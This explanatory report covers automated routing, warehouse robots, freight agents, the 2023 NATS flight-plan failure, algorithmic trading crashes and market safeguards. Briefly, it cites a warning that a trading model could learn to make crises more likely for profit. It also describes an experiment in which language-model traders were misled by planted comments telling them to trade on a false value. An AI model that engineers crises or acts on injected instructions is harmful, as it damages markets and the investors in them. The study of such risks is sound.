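If a customer is normally between the third and tenth stop, ORION can schedule the delivery twelfth, but only if the saving is greater than the penalty for changing the usual order. It also penalizes left turns and zigzagging across busy streets. When the team demonstrated the new version in 2007, a vice president asked whether UPS had been rewarding drivers for doing the wrong thing for years.

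Some of ORION's routes still look odd. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a driver passing several homes with deliveries due because ORION had calculated that returning later would be cheaper.

In the system Holland's team describes, planners decide which van serves which area, how much time to allow before each deadline and how closely a route must follow the usual order. ORION chooses the order of stops. While workers load the vans, it recalculates every route once a minute, and planners can move parcels between vans if a driver has too much work. UPS has since added a version that also updates routes during the day as traffic and collections change, so planners have less chance to look at a route before a driver follows it.

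ORION, UPS's routing software, cost $295 million to develop and introduce, and UPS says it had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. With all 55,000 American drivers using it, the company expected to save $300–400 million and 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day. UPS analysts outside the project checked the savings, but they reported to the company's own finance chief.

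It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from the algorithm. Staff spent an average of six days preparing each route, including training and correcting maps, or 330,000 working days for 55,000 routes. Better maps and up-to-date records might have saved some miles without ORION.

### When drivers know better

Holland and his co-authors admit that some drivers can do better than ORION, partly because it misses things a person would easily notice. They don't report how often drivers depart from its routes. They gave staff a key for sending puzzling routes to the engineers, who used these reports to find errors in the data and improve the algorithm.

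*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) examined historical Amazon routes from several American depots and found that drivers tended to group their stops by zone instead of taking the fastest overall route. The paper compared these routes with a calculated shortest-time route, not with Amazon's instructions, so it doesn't show that drivers disobeyed them.

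A calculated route may be impractical for reasons the map doesn't show. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) reports a survey of twenty delivery riders in and around Bengaluru, which found problems including routes that crossed water, railway lines or pedestrian areas. The researchers then had a language model check each leg of a route for these problems.

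Some companies let drivers choose their own routes. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), a paper on driver misconduct, describes a firm whose drivers decide the order of their deliveries and record in an app whether each one succeeded. Software that relies on those records can make errors if a driver enters a false one.

### Robots on the warehouse floor

In Amazon's warehouses, some robots carry shelves to workers and others carry parcels to chutes. Finding the shortest path for one robot is easy, but hundreds of them share a floor and get in each other's way.

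Amazon says it has deployed a million robots across more than 300 sites. In 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, a trained model that it says will coordinate them and cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon didn't explain in the announcement how it arrived at that figure.

*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) compared four models on how well they predicted warehouse robots' movements over the next 60 seconds. The test data covered seven days on seven warehouse floors that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The best model on most measures uses data about each robot's nearest neighbours to predict its next action. Its predicted positions were off by about 8.7 metres on average, but its error for congestion delays was only 3.4%. If robots really lost 20% of their travel time to congestion, a 3.4% error would put the estimate at about 19.3% or 20.7%. A model that treated the whole floor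 as a picture had an error of 187% for congestion delays.

Predictions shorten journeys only if other software uses them to choose better routes or reschedule work, because even the best model learns to imitate the existing traffic, including its jams. The paper describes such uses as still in development. A 10% cut in travel time wouldn't mean 10% more orders, because robots also spend time waiting. If a robot travels for five minutes and then waits at a workstation for three, the cut saves 30 seconds out of eight minutes, or about 6%.

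Robots move too often for a person to approve each step. In the paper's simulations, a fixed rule prevents collisions by making a robot wait if another has already reserved the space. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports how often warehouse workers override the software or don't follow its instructions.

### Agents that arrange freight

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, finds trucks and other transport for companies with goods to ship. It began using large language models in 2023, and its AI agents now quote prices, process orders, classify freight, book appointments and track shipments.

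C.H. Robinson's *Artificial Intelligence Has Now Performed Over 3 Million Shipping Tasks* (2025) gives a running total up to 16 April 2025, which includes more than a million price quotes and a million orders. A presentation by C.H. Robinson (2026) reports hundreds of agents and "millions" of tasks.

The company's strategy chief called the total "3 million manual tasks our people didn't have to do", which suggests that agents complete many tasks without approval. According to the 2026 presentation, people train the agents and contribute reasoning and knowledge of the situation. It is still unclear which quotes or orders an employee must approve.

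The number of tasks is also weak evidence of how well the agents do them. A broker often quotes a price before it has hired a truck. Suppose the truck will cost $2,000, and the agent's quotes average $2,200 but vary between $1,900 and $2,500. Customers are more likely to accept the low quotes, so the broker could lose money even though its average quote is above cost. Investors were unconvinced. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson delivers on AI, but investors still skeptical* reported that the company's shares had fallen 8.8% since its last earnings announcement, though share prices fall for many reasons.

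The performance figures for ORION, DeepFleet and the freight agents all come from the companies that use them. An independent test could randomly assign similar routes, warehouse floors or orders to either the new system or the old one, as Amazon did in its own trial of ordering software. It could also count errors and human corrections, which the headline figures leave out. Outside investigators have examined Britain's flight-planning software in much more detail, but only after it failed.

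### The British air-traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, Britain's main air-traffic control provider. The software followed rules that programmers had written and did not use AI. The fullest account is the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the regulator appointed.

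An airline's flight plan lists waypoints, which are named points along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to NATS. The NATS software then picks out the British part of the route for controllers. At 08:32 it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and took these steps:

1. It found the point where the flight would enter British airspace.
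2. It looked for the exit point. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, and neither was in the airline's original plan, so the software rejected both.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The software found DVL in the original plan and accepted it. But there, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The flight now seemed to leave Britain before it arrived. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, to keep false information from reaching controllers.

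The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected too. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

The two systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This protects well against independent faults. If each machine has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, both will break down on the same day only once in a million days. But if the software has a flaw and both machines receive the same data, the flaw that stops one will also stop the other. Two copies of one trained model also share the same flaws, so one can't serve as a backup against a flaw in the other.

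NATS uses different software in the main and backup systems for its most safety-critical equipment, such as radar, but told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing this more widely. A cheaper precaution would have been to stop the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system. The software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented this.

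NATS defended the shutdown by saying the software couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many. It also points out that the system had processed more than 15 million plans, and that this failure required a combination of six unusual features. But tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to staff for manual handling and continued with the others. NATS hadn't known about the check that would have done this, and a 2021 rewrite had left it out.

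Restarting the system didn't help, because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the software again each time it reconnected.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff start entering plans by hand |
| 08:59 | An engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 11:00 | NATS and Eurocontrol limit traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | A specialist engineer arrives after remote repairs fail |
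| 12:32 | The four-hour store of flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers hold a call with the manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The manual fallback was far too slow for the traffic. Staff had seven terminals, meant for correcting the few plans the software rejected. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 at busy times. They also had to give priority to changes for aircraft already in the air. This kept flights safe, and the panel found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. But cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers, and the total cost was probably £75–100 million.

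NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff to do 80% of the software's work by hand during the busiest seven months, which would cost £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that the expense wasn't justified. Even if the extra staff could have prevented the entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if a failure this large happened at least once every seven to nine years.

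## How trading programs decide and place orders

A stock exchange sets prices continuously by matching offers to buy with offers to sell, and most of the offers come from programs. About 75% of transactions on Dutch trading venues were algorithmic in 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes Market Watch on algorithmic trading* (2023), a summary of a report by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM. Some trading programs follow fixed rules, and others use trained models. More recently, experimenters have given language models real money to trade with.

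### The order book

For each share, an exchange keeps a list of unfilled orders called the order book. A very small one might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.03 | 800 |
| Sell | $50.02 | 500 |
| Sell | $50.01 | 300 |
| Buy | $49.99 | 400 |
| Buy | $49.98 | 600 |

These are all limit orders, which state the worst price the trader will accept. A market order states only a quantity and trades immediately at the best prices available. If someone sends a market order to sell 700 shares, 400 go to the buyers at $49.99 and the other 300 to the buyers at $49.98. The seller gets an average of $49.986 a share, and the sale lowers the best price available to the next seller to $49.98.

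The seller could instead place a limit order at $50.01. That would earn over two cents more per share, but exchanges usually fill older orders at the same price first, so 300 shares would be ahead of it in the queue. If the price falls, the order may never trade.

### Predicting prices, executing orders and making a market

The gap between the best buying and selling prices, here two cents, is called the spread. It makes it hard to profit from predicting small price moves. Suppose a model correctly predicts 52% of the time whether a price will next move up or down by one cent. Each bet earns 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 cents a share on average, but a trader who buys and then sells with market orders pays the two-cent spread. A program that has to trade anyway can still use the forecast to decide whether to wait a few seconds.

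Execution programs start from a decision someone else has made, such as a pension fund's decision to sell 100,000 shares, and try to get a good price. The AFM distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out an order, from trading algorithms, which can also decide whether to trade.

A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread between the two prices. If it buys at $49.99 and sells at $50.01, it makes two cents a share. The danger is trading with someone better informed. Measured against the midpoint of $50.00, buying at $49.99 normally earns one cent a share. But if bad news has just cut the share's value to $49.90, the same purchase loses nine cents. If more than one trade in ten loses nine cents a share and the rest earn one, the market maker loses money overall.

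Market makers keep cancelling and replacing their orders, and the fastest firms race to do it within millionths of a second. Market makers also have to control how many shares they hold. A program that has bought too many can lower the prices at which it offers to buy and sell, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers.

### Selling 100,000 shares

A large seller faces a dilemma. Selling everything at once uses up the best offers and pushes the price down. Selling slowly gives new buyers time to arrive, but the price may fall in the meantime for unrelated reasons. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned this into an optimisation problem:

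minimise E + λV

Here the cost of a sale is the difference between the shares' value at the starting price and what the seller receives. E is the expected cost, V is its variance (the square of the standard deviation) and λ is how strongly the seller dislikes risk. With λ = 0, only the expected cost matters, and the seller should spread the sale evenly over time. A higher λ favours selling sooner.

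Suppose the shares start at $50, each 1,000 shares in a slice lowers the price for that slice by half a cent, and the effect fades before the next slice half an hour later. Selling 100,000 shares in a single block then lowers the price by 50 cents per share, which costs the seller $50,000. Selling them in ten slices of 10,000 lowers the price of each slice by 5 cents per share, for a total cost of $5,000.

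The slices take four and a half hours, however. If the price typically moves by 20 cents in half an hour, the risk depends on how many shares are still unsold during each interval:

V = 0.20² × (90,000² + 80,000² + … + 10,000²) = 1.14 billion

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about $33,800. If price moves follow a bell curve, the ten slices will cost more than the block about one time in eleven.

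The best schedule for a moderately cautious seller starts with a large slice and then tapers off. With λ = 0.00001, the results are:

| Schedule | Expected cost | Standard deviation | E + λV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | $50,000 | $0 | 50,000 |
| Ten equal slices | $5,000 | $33,800 | 16,400 |
| Ten shrinking slices, from about 25,000 shares to 3,400 | $7,300 | $22,500 | 12,400 |

A seller ten times as averse to risk would prefer selling everything in one block to selling in ten equal slices, but would do better still by selling about 58,000 shares immediately and the rest in rapidly shrinking slices.

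The example makes slicing look better than it is. Real buyers may notice a long series of sales and lower their offers, and some of the price change may be permanent. The lecture slides *Market impact models and optimal execution algorithms* describe a different pattern in real markets, called the square-root law. The average price change over a whole order grows with the square root of its size, so selling four times as many shares moves the price about twice as far. Earlier trades in the order also move the price more than later ones, so the seller can't treat each slice as independent of those before it.

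### Where machine learning comes in

A trading program can decide and place orders without a trained model. A program that sells ten equal slices on a timetable follows fixed rules, and one that solves the Almgren–Chriss problem is an optimiser. Trained models can improve the estimates these programs use or replace part of the decision procedure.

Price prediction is the best-documented use. The AFM studied four major Dutch proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money. *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of their algorithms for heavily traded, standardised products, such as shares and futures, relied on machine learning. The models continuously predict a product's value, and the programs change or cancel orders to match. If the predicted value of the share in the example rises from $50.00 to $50.02, a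 market maker's program should cancel its offer to sell at $50.01. The AFM warned that the models' complexity creates serious risks, including that firms may not be able to explain what their algorithms do.

Choosing where to trade is another prediction problem, because many shares trade on several exchanges and on private venues that don't display orders. Suppose a seller can get a guaranteed $49.99 for a share on an exchange, or $50.00 on a private venue if a buyer turns up there. If no buyer does, the seller expects to get only $49.97 later. The private venue is the better choice if the chance of a trade there is above two thirds. A model trained on past orders can estimate that chance for each venue, time of day and order size.

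A program trained by reinforcement learning can set the whole execution schedule. It observes the order book, the time left and the shares still unsold, then chooses how much to sell and at what price. Its reward is higher when it sells at a better price. Old records were enough to train Amazon's ordering policy, but an execution program is harder to train because it has to learn how its own orders affect the price. Recorded order books don't show how other traders would have responded to an extra sale, so a simulator has to estimate their response.

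### Where language models come in

Language models can read material that price models can't use directly. A model might read a company's announcement, score it from −1 for very bad news to +1 for very good, and pass the score to an ordinary trading program. This kind of scoring is called sentiment analysis. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) that firms increasingly use AI to support sentiment analysis, algorithmic trading and investment research. The finding covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how much of this work language models do. Language models are too slow for the fastest trading, in which firms compete to react first.

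A language model can also write a trading strategy as computer code and test it on past prices. This makes it easy to try many strategies, but some will look good by chance. If each worthless strategy has a 5% chance of looking good on past data, about five of every 100 will appear to succeed. The test is even less reliable if the model's training data includes news from the test period, because the strategies may favor companies already reported to have done well.

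The most direct use is to let a language-model agent place trades itself. Financial firms say they rarely do this.

### How much firms let AI decide

The newest official figures for Britain come from the 2026 Bank of England survey, which the bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that each survey covered a different set of firms.

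Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could have agents at several levels of authority:

| What the agents can do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

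The 2% here is a share of firms, about two of the 105, while the 2024 survey's 2% was a share of AI uses, so the two figures aren't comparable. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive actions such as executing trades or making payments, even counting plans for the coming year.

These figures are compatible with the AFM's 80% to 100% because they measure different things. The AFM counted algorithms with trained prediction models at four specialist trading firms. The British survey asked about agents, and its respondents included banks and insurers, many of which do little fast trading. A firm can let a trained model change thousands of orders an hour and still forbid a language-model agent from placing any. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), a broader survey of 323 institutions, found that 53% used AI or intended to within a year, with the share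 as high as 75% among large asset managers and proprietary traders.

Large firms are cautious about the newer systems. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. This restriction presumably doesn't cover conventional trading algorithms, which have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one. Traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (2026) mentioned the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They may well be right, although they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

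Firms also depend on outside suppliers for much of their AI. In the British survey, suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material to their business, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. If many firms use the same supplier, one faulty update could affect them all at once. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed indicators for tracking dependence on suppliers.

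### Language models trade with real money

The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI company Nof1. In its first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 and the same instructions to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to test whether a language model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance".

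The models traded perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date. Traders can bet on a fall as well as a rise, and can use borrowed money to multiply their gains and losses. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
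| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The language models in a crypto trading contest together lost about 30% of their $60,000. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63%, and that GPT-5, Gemini and Grok bet on falling prices more often than the others.

The rankings are weak evidence of skill. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reported that, earlier in the contest, DeepSeek was in first place with a 46% gain and GPT-5 was in last place with a 75% loss. From then until the end, DeepSeek's balance fell by about 28%, while GPT-5's rose by about 65%.

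A trading contest of about two weeks is too short to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a skilled trader earns 50% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 80%. Over 17 days, the average gain is 50% × 17/365, or about 2.3%. The standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of time, to 80% × √(17/365), or about 17%, so luck affects the result far more than skill over this period. It would take about ten years for the trader's average gain to reach twice the standard deviation. If six traders had no skill and traded independently, with the same spread of results, the best of them would still gain at least 22% in almost half of such contests.

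The losses are somewhat more informative, because a trader that loses over 40% of its money in a fortnight is taking large risks, whatever its skill at predicting prices. But the six models traded in the same market over the same days, so their results aren't six independent tests. Newer models have since replaced all six.

The published table also gives only one result per model, and identical runs can differ widely, as they did in the beer game. A better trading test would run many copies of each model in rising, falling and quiet markets. It would also compare them with a program that trades at random using the same amount of borrowed money.

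## How automated markets fail, and what stops them

A trading program that loses money mainly hurts its owner. The damage spreads when its orders move prices and cause other traders, many of them also automated, to react. The two best-documented cases are the American flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's loss in 2012. Neither case involved machine learning, and in both the programs ran exactly as coded.

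### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates America's futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates its share markets. Their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released in September 2010, gives the official account of that day. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings.

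At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. It set an execution algorithm to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

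That rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of buyers, but many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, which hold contracts only briefly and soon began selling them to each other. Suppose the market normally trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700 in the next minute, even though no new investors have arrived. Those sales give the traders more contracts to pass on, which raises the volume again. At 2,700 contracts a minute, the whole sale would take 28 minutes instead of 83.

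The real program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program could have filled them all in 23 seconds.

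At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover.

Many shares kept falling. Other traders had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were nearly back to normal.

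### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, rejected the idea that one customer's sale was to blame. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence, because the program's rule kept its share at about 9% however much harm it did.

A better question is whether the sale was large enough to cause the fall. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated the effect of the sale from its size and the market's normal volume and volatility. Their formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling magnified its effect. That would fit the official account, since the 9% rule set the speed, but their formula doesn't include speed, so it can't be used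 to test the idea.

Another explanation is that the link between the futures and share markets broke down. If traders stop buying futures and selling the matching shares, a seller of futures can reach only the buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found what they describe as suggestive evidence of this breakdown, which would have made the sale far more costly for the fund.

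In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty the next year, but some researchers think it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash.

High-frequency traders were an early suspect. Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The combined holdings of these firms and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. An early version of this study contributed to the official report, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the two accounts are not independent.

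The fund's sale remains the most likely trigger, but the market was already short of buyers, so it is still uncertain how much of the fall the sale caused.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a faulty software installation nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

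Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

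In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician installed the code but missed one of the router's eight servers, and no one checked the work.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same orders started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the server bought 100, then kept buying. In control-loop terms, the program acted without measuring the result. Another part of Knight's system recorded the orders as complete but didn't send this information to the router.

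In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades and the price moved by over 10%.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits for each account and lagged when trading was heavy.

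Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight's account for the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing in the software stopped orders when the account passed it. Enforcing the limit could have helped, because if the final positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

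The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

### When many programs make the same move

Knight's failure started inside one firm. A market can also fail because many programs sell at once, even if each works as its owner intended. This is called herding, and shared models and data make it more likely.

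Suppose an investment fund has $100 million of its own money and borrows $400 million to buy $500 million of shares. Its lenders allow it to hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If prices fall by 5%, its shares are worth $475 million and its own money falls to $75 million. It can now hold only $375 million of shares, so it must sell $100 million. One such sale is manageable, but if 50 funds used similar models and bought the same shares, they must sell $5 billion together, which lowers the price and forces them to sell again.

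Adding more traders doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula to show why:

variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

Here σ is the standard deviation of each trader's error, ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors and N is the number of traders. Suppose σ is $1. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and the average error of 100 traders has a standard deviation of 10 cents. If ρ is 0.5, that standard deviation is 71 cents with either 100 or 10,000 traders.

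### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that firms could take similar positions if they relied on a few suppliers' models, the same data or similar designs, and might then all sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

The same document gave reasons why AI might make markets safer. Better risk management could leave fewer firms unprepared for a fall in prices, and more personalised investment advice could make investors less alike. Models that trade by themselves did not appear to be widely used at that time.

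The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that trading firms still used their more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. The Bank expected this to change if AI began to beat older models in tests. It therefore asked both whether each firm understood its own model and whether regulators could detect many firms' models acting together and intervene in time.

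Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had made a similar case a week earlier in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She proposed studying whether markets need an equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She also raised the idea of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

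These are proposals to investigate, and a parliamentary committee has accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The bank rejected the charge, Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. It is working with the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, to build a simulated market called Project Logos, in which language-model agents manage portfolios.

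### Do language-model traders herd?

Experiments give some evidence, and the results depend on what the traders know. Ross and colleagues first gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. More capable models were more alike. Models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies, although seven models are a small sample. If the result holds, a firm can't avoid herding just by choosing a different supplier.

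The team then built a simulated market in which an asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely. The models agreed with each other, which helped because their information was accurate.

In another version, every model also read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with every time when the comments were neutral.

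This test is harsh because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, and each market contained copies of a single model. It shows how badly a shared false story could affect such traders, but not how often that would happen. Real traders can check a rumour against other sources, and some profit by betting against it.

Other experiments suggest that AI could calm a panic. People often herd by copying each other. If the first two traders buy, a third may buy too, despite having private information that suggests selling, and a fourth may then copy all three. Economists call this an information cascade. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study in which Hansen and Lee (2025) took an experiment of this kind that had been run on finance professionals and repeated it with language models. The models followed their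 own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades affected 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found language models steadier than people. In a type of experiment known for producing bubbles and crashes, the models generally kept prices near the true value, but their final results were more alike than those of human traders.

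The experiments that show less copying don't rule out herding through shared data. Hansen and Lee gave each trader separate information. If a hundred copies of one model read the same news, they can all sell at once without copying each other. Models can also follow an outside opinion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from the text they were given. The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

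Mixing models may not be enough to keep a market stable either. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which tested 15 language models, found that mixed markets could swing widely without an outside shock. Some profitable agents also made prices more volatile.

### Limits before an order leaves the firm

Regulators can limit the damage without settling the herding question, because most existing defences work the same way whether an order comes from a trained model, a fixed rule or a person's typing error.

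| Defence | When it acts | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Before an order reaches the exchange | Brokers must block likely errors and orders above preset credit or capital limits | Algorithmic traders must limit the price, size and value of orders |
| Kill switch | While a program is trading | The market access rule has no separate kill-switch requirement | Algorithmic traders must be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately |
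| Circuit breaker | After a large price move | The whole market pauses after a fall of 7% or 13% and closes after 20%, and single shares have their own pauses | Exchanges must be able to pause trading, and they set their own thresholds |
| Cancelled trades | After the trade | Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices | Exchanges must be able to cancel or correct trades in exceptional cases |

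The American limits come from the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted six months after the flash crash. The rule also requires brokers to review their controls every year and their chief executives to certify them. The European requirements come from a 2014 law called MiFID II and its detailed rules, which took effect in 2018.

Knight was already subject to the American rule. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked. The review didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

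The SEC found that Knight had several checks at earlier stages but too few where orders left the router. A check there could have compared the number of shares in outgoing orders with the number in customers' orders and blocked the excess.

Limits stopped only part of a mistaken order in London in May 2022. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but made a typing error that created an order for $444 billion. The trader could dismiss the on-screen warnings without reading them all. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices across Europe fell briefly.

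Limits on the size of each order would probably not have stopped the flash crash, because the program sold in small pieces and the fund could afford the trade. A price limit might have, because a program that stopped when the price fell 2% would have sold fewer contracts as buyers withdrew. But the fund would then have lacked the protection it wanted just as prices were falling.

### Switching off one firm

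If a bad order passes the limits, the firm's next defence is a kill switch. Europe's rules also require firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Knight lost about $850,000 on average in five seconds of trading.

A person or another program still has to decide to use the switch. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router continued to send orders. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm can set that rule beforehand, such as "disconnect if the position exceeds $2 million", and have software apply it.

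Switching off automated trading can protect a firm, but it also creates risks. The firm still holds whatever it has already bought, and the prices of those holdings may keep moving. If the firm is a market maker, its offers to buy disappear too. One firm's withdrawal makes little difference in a busy market, but if a sudden fall in prices triggers many firms' switches at once, the remaining sellers have hardly anyone to sell to, which can worsen the crash.

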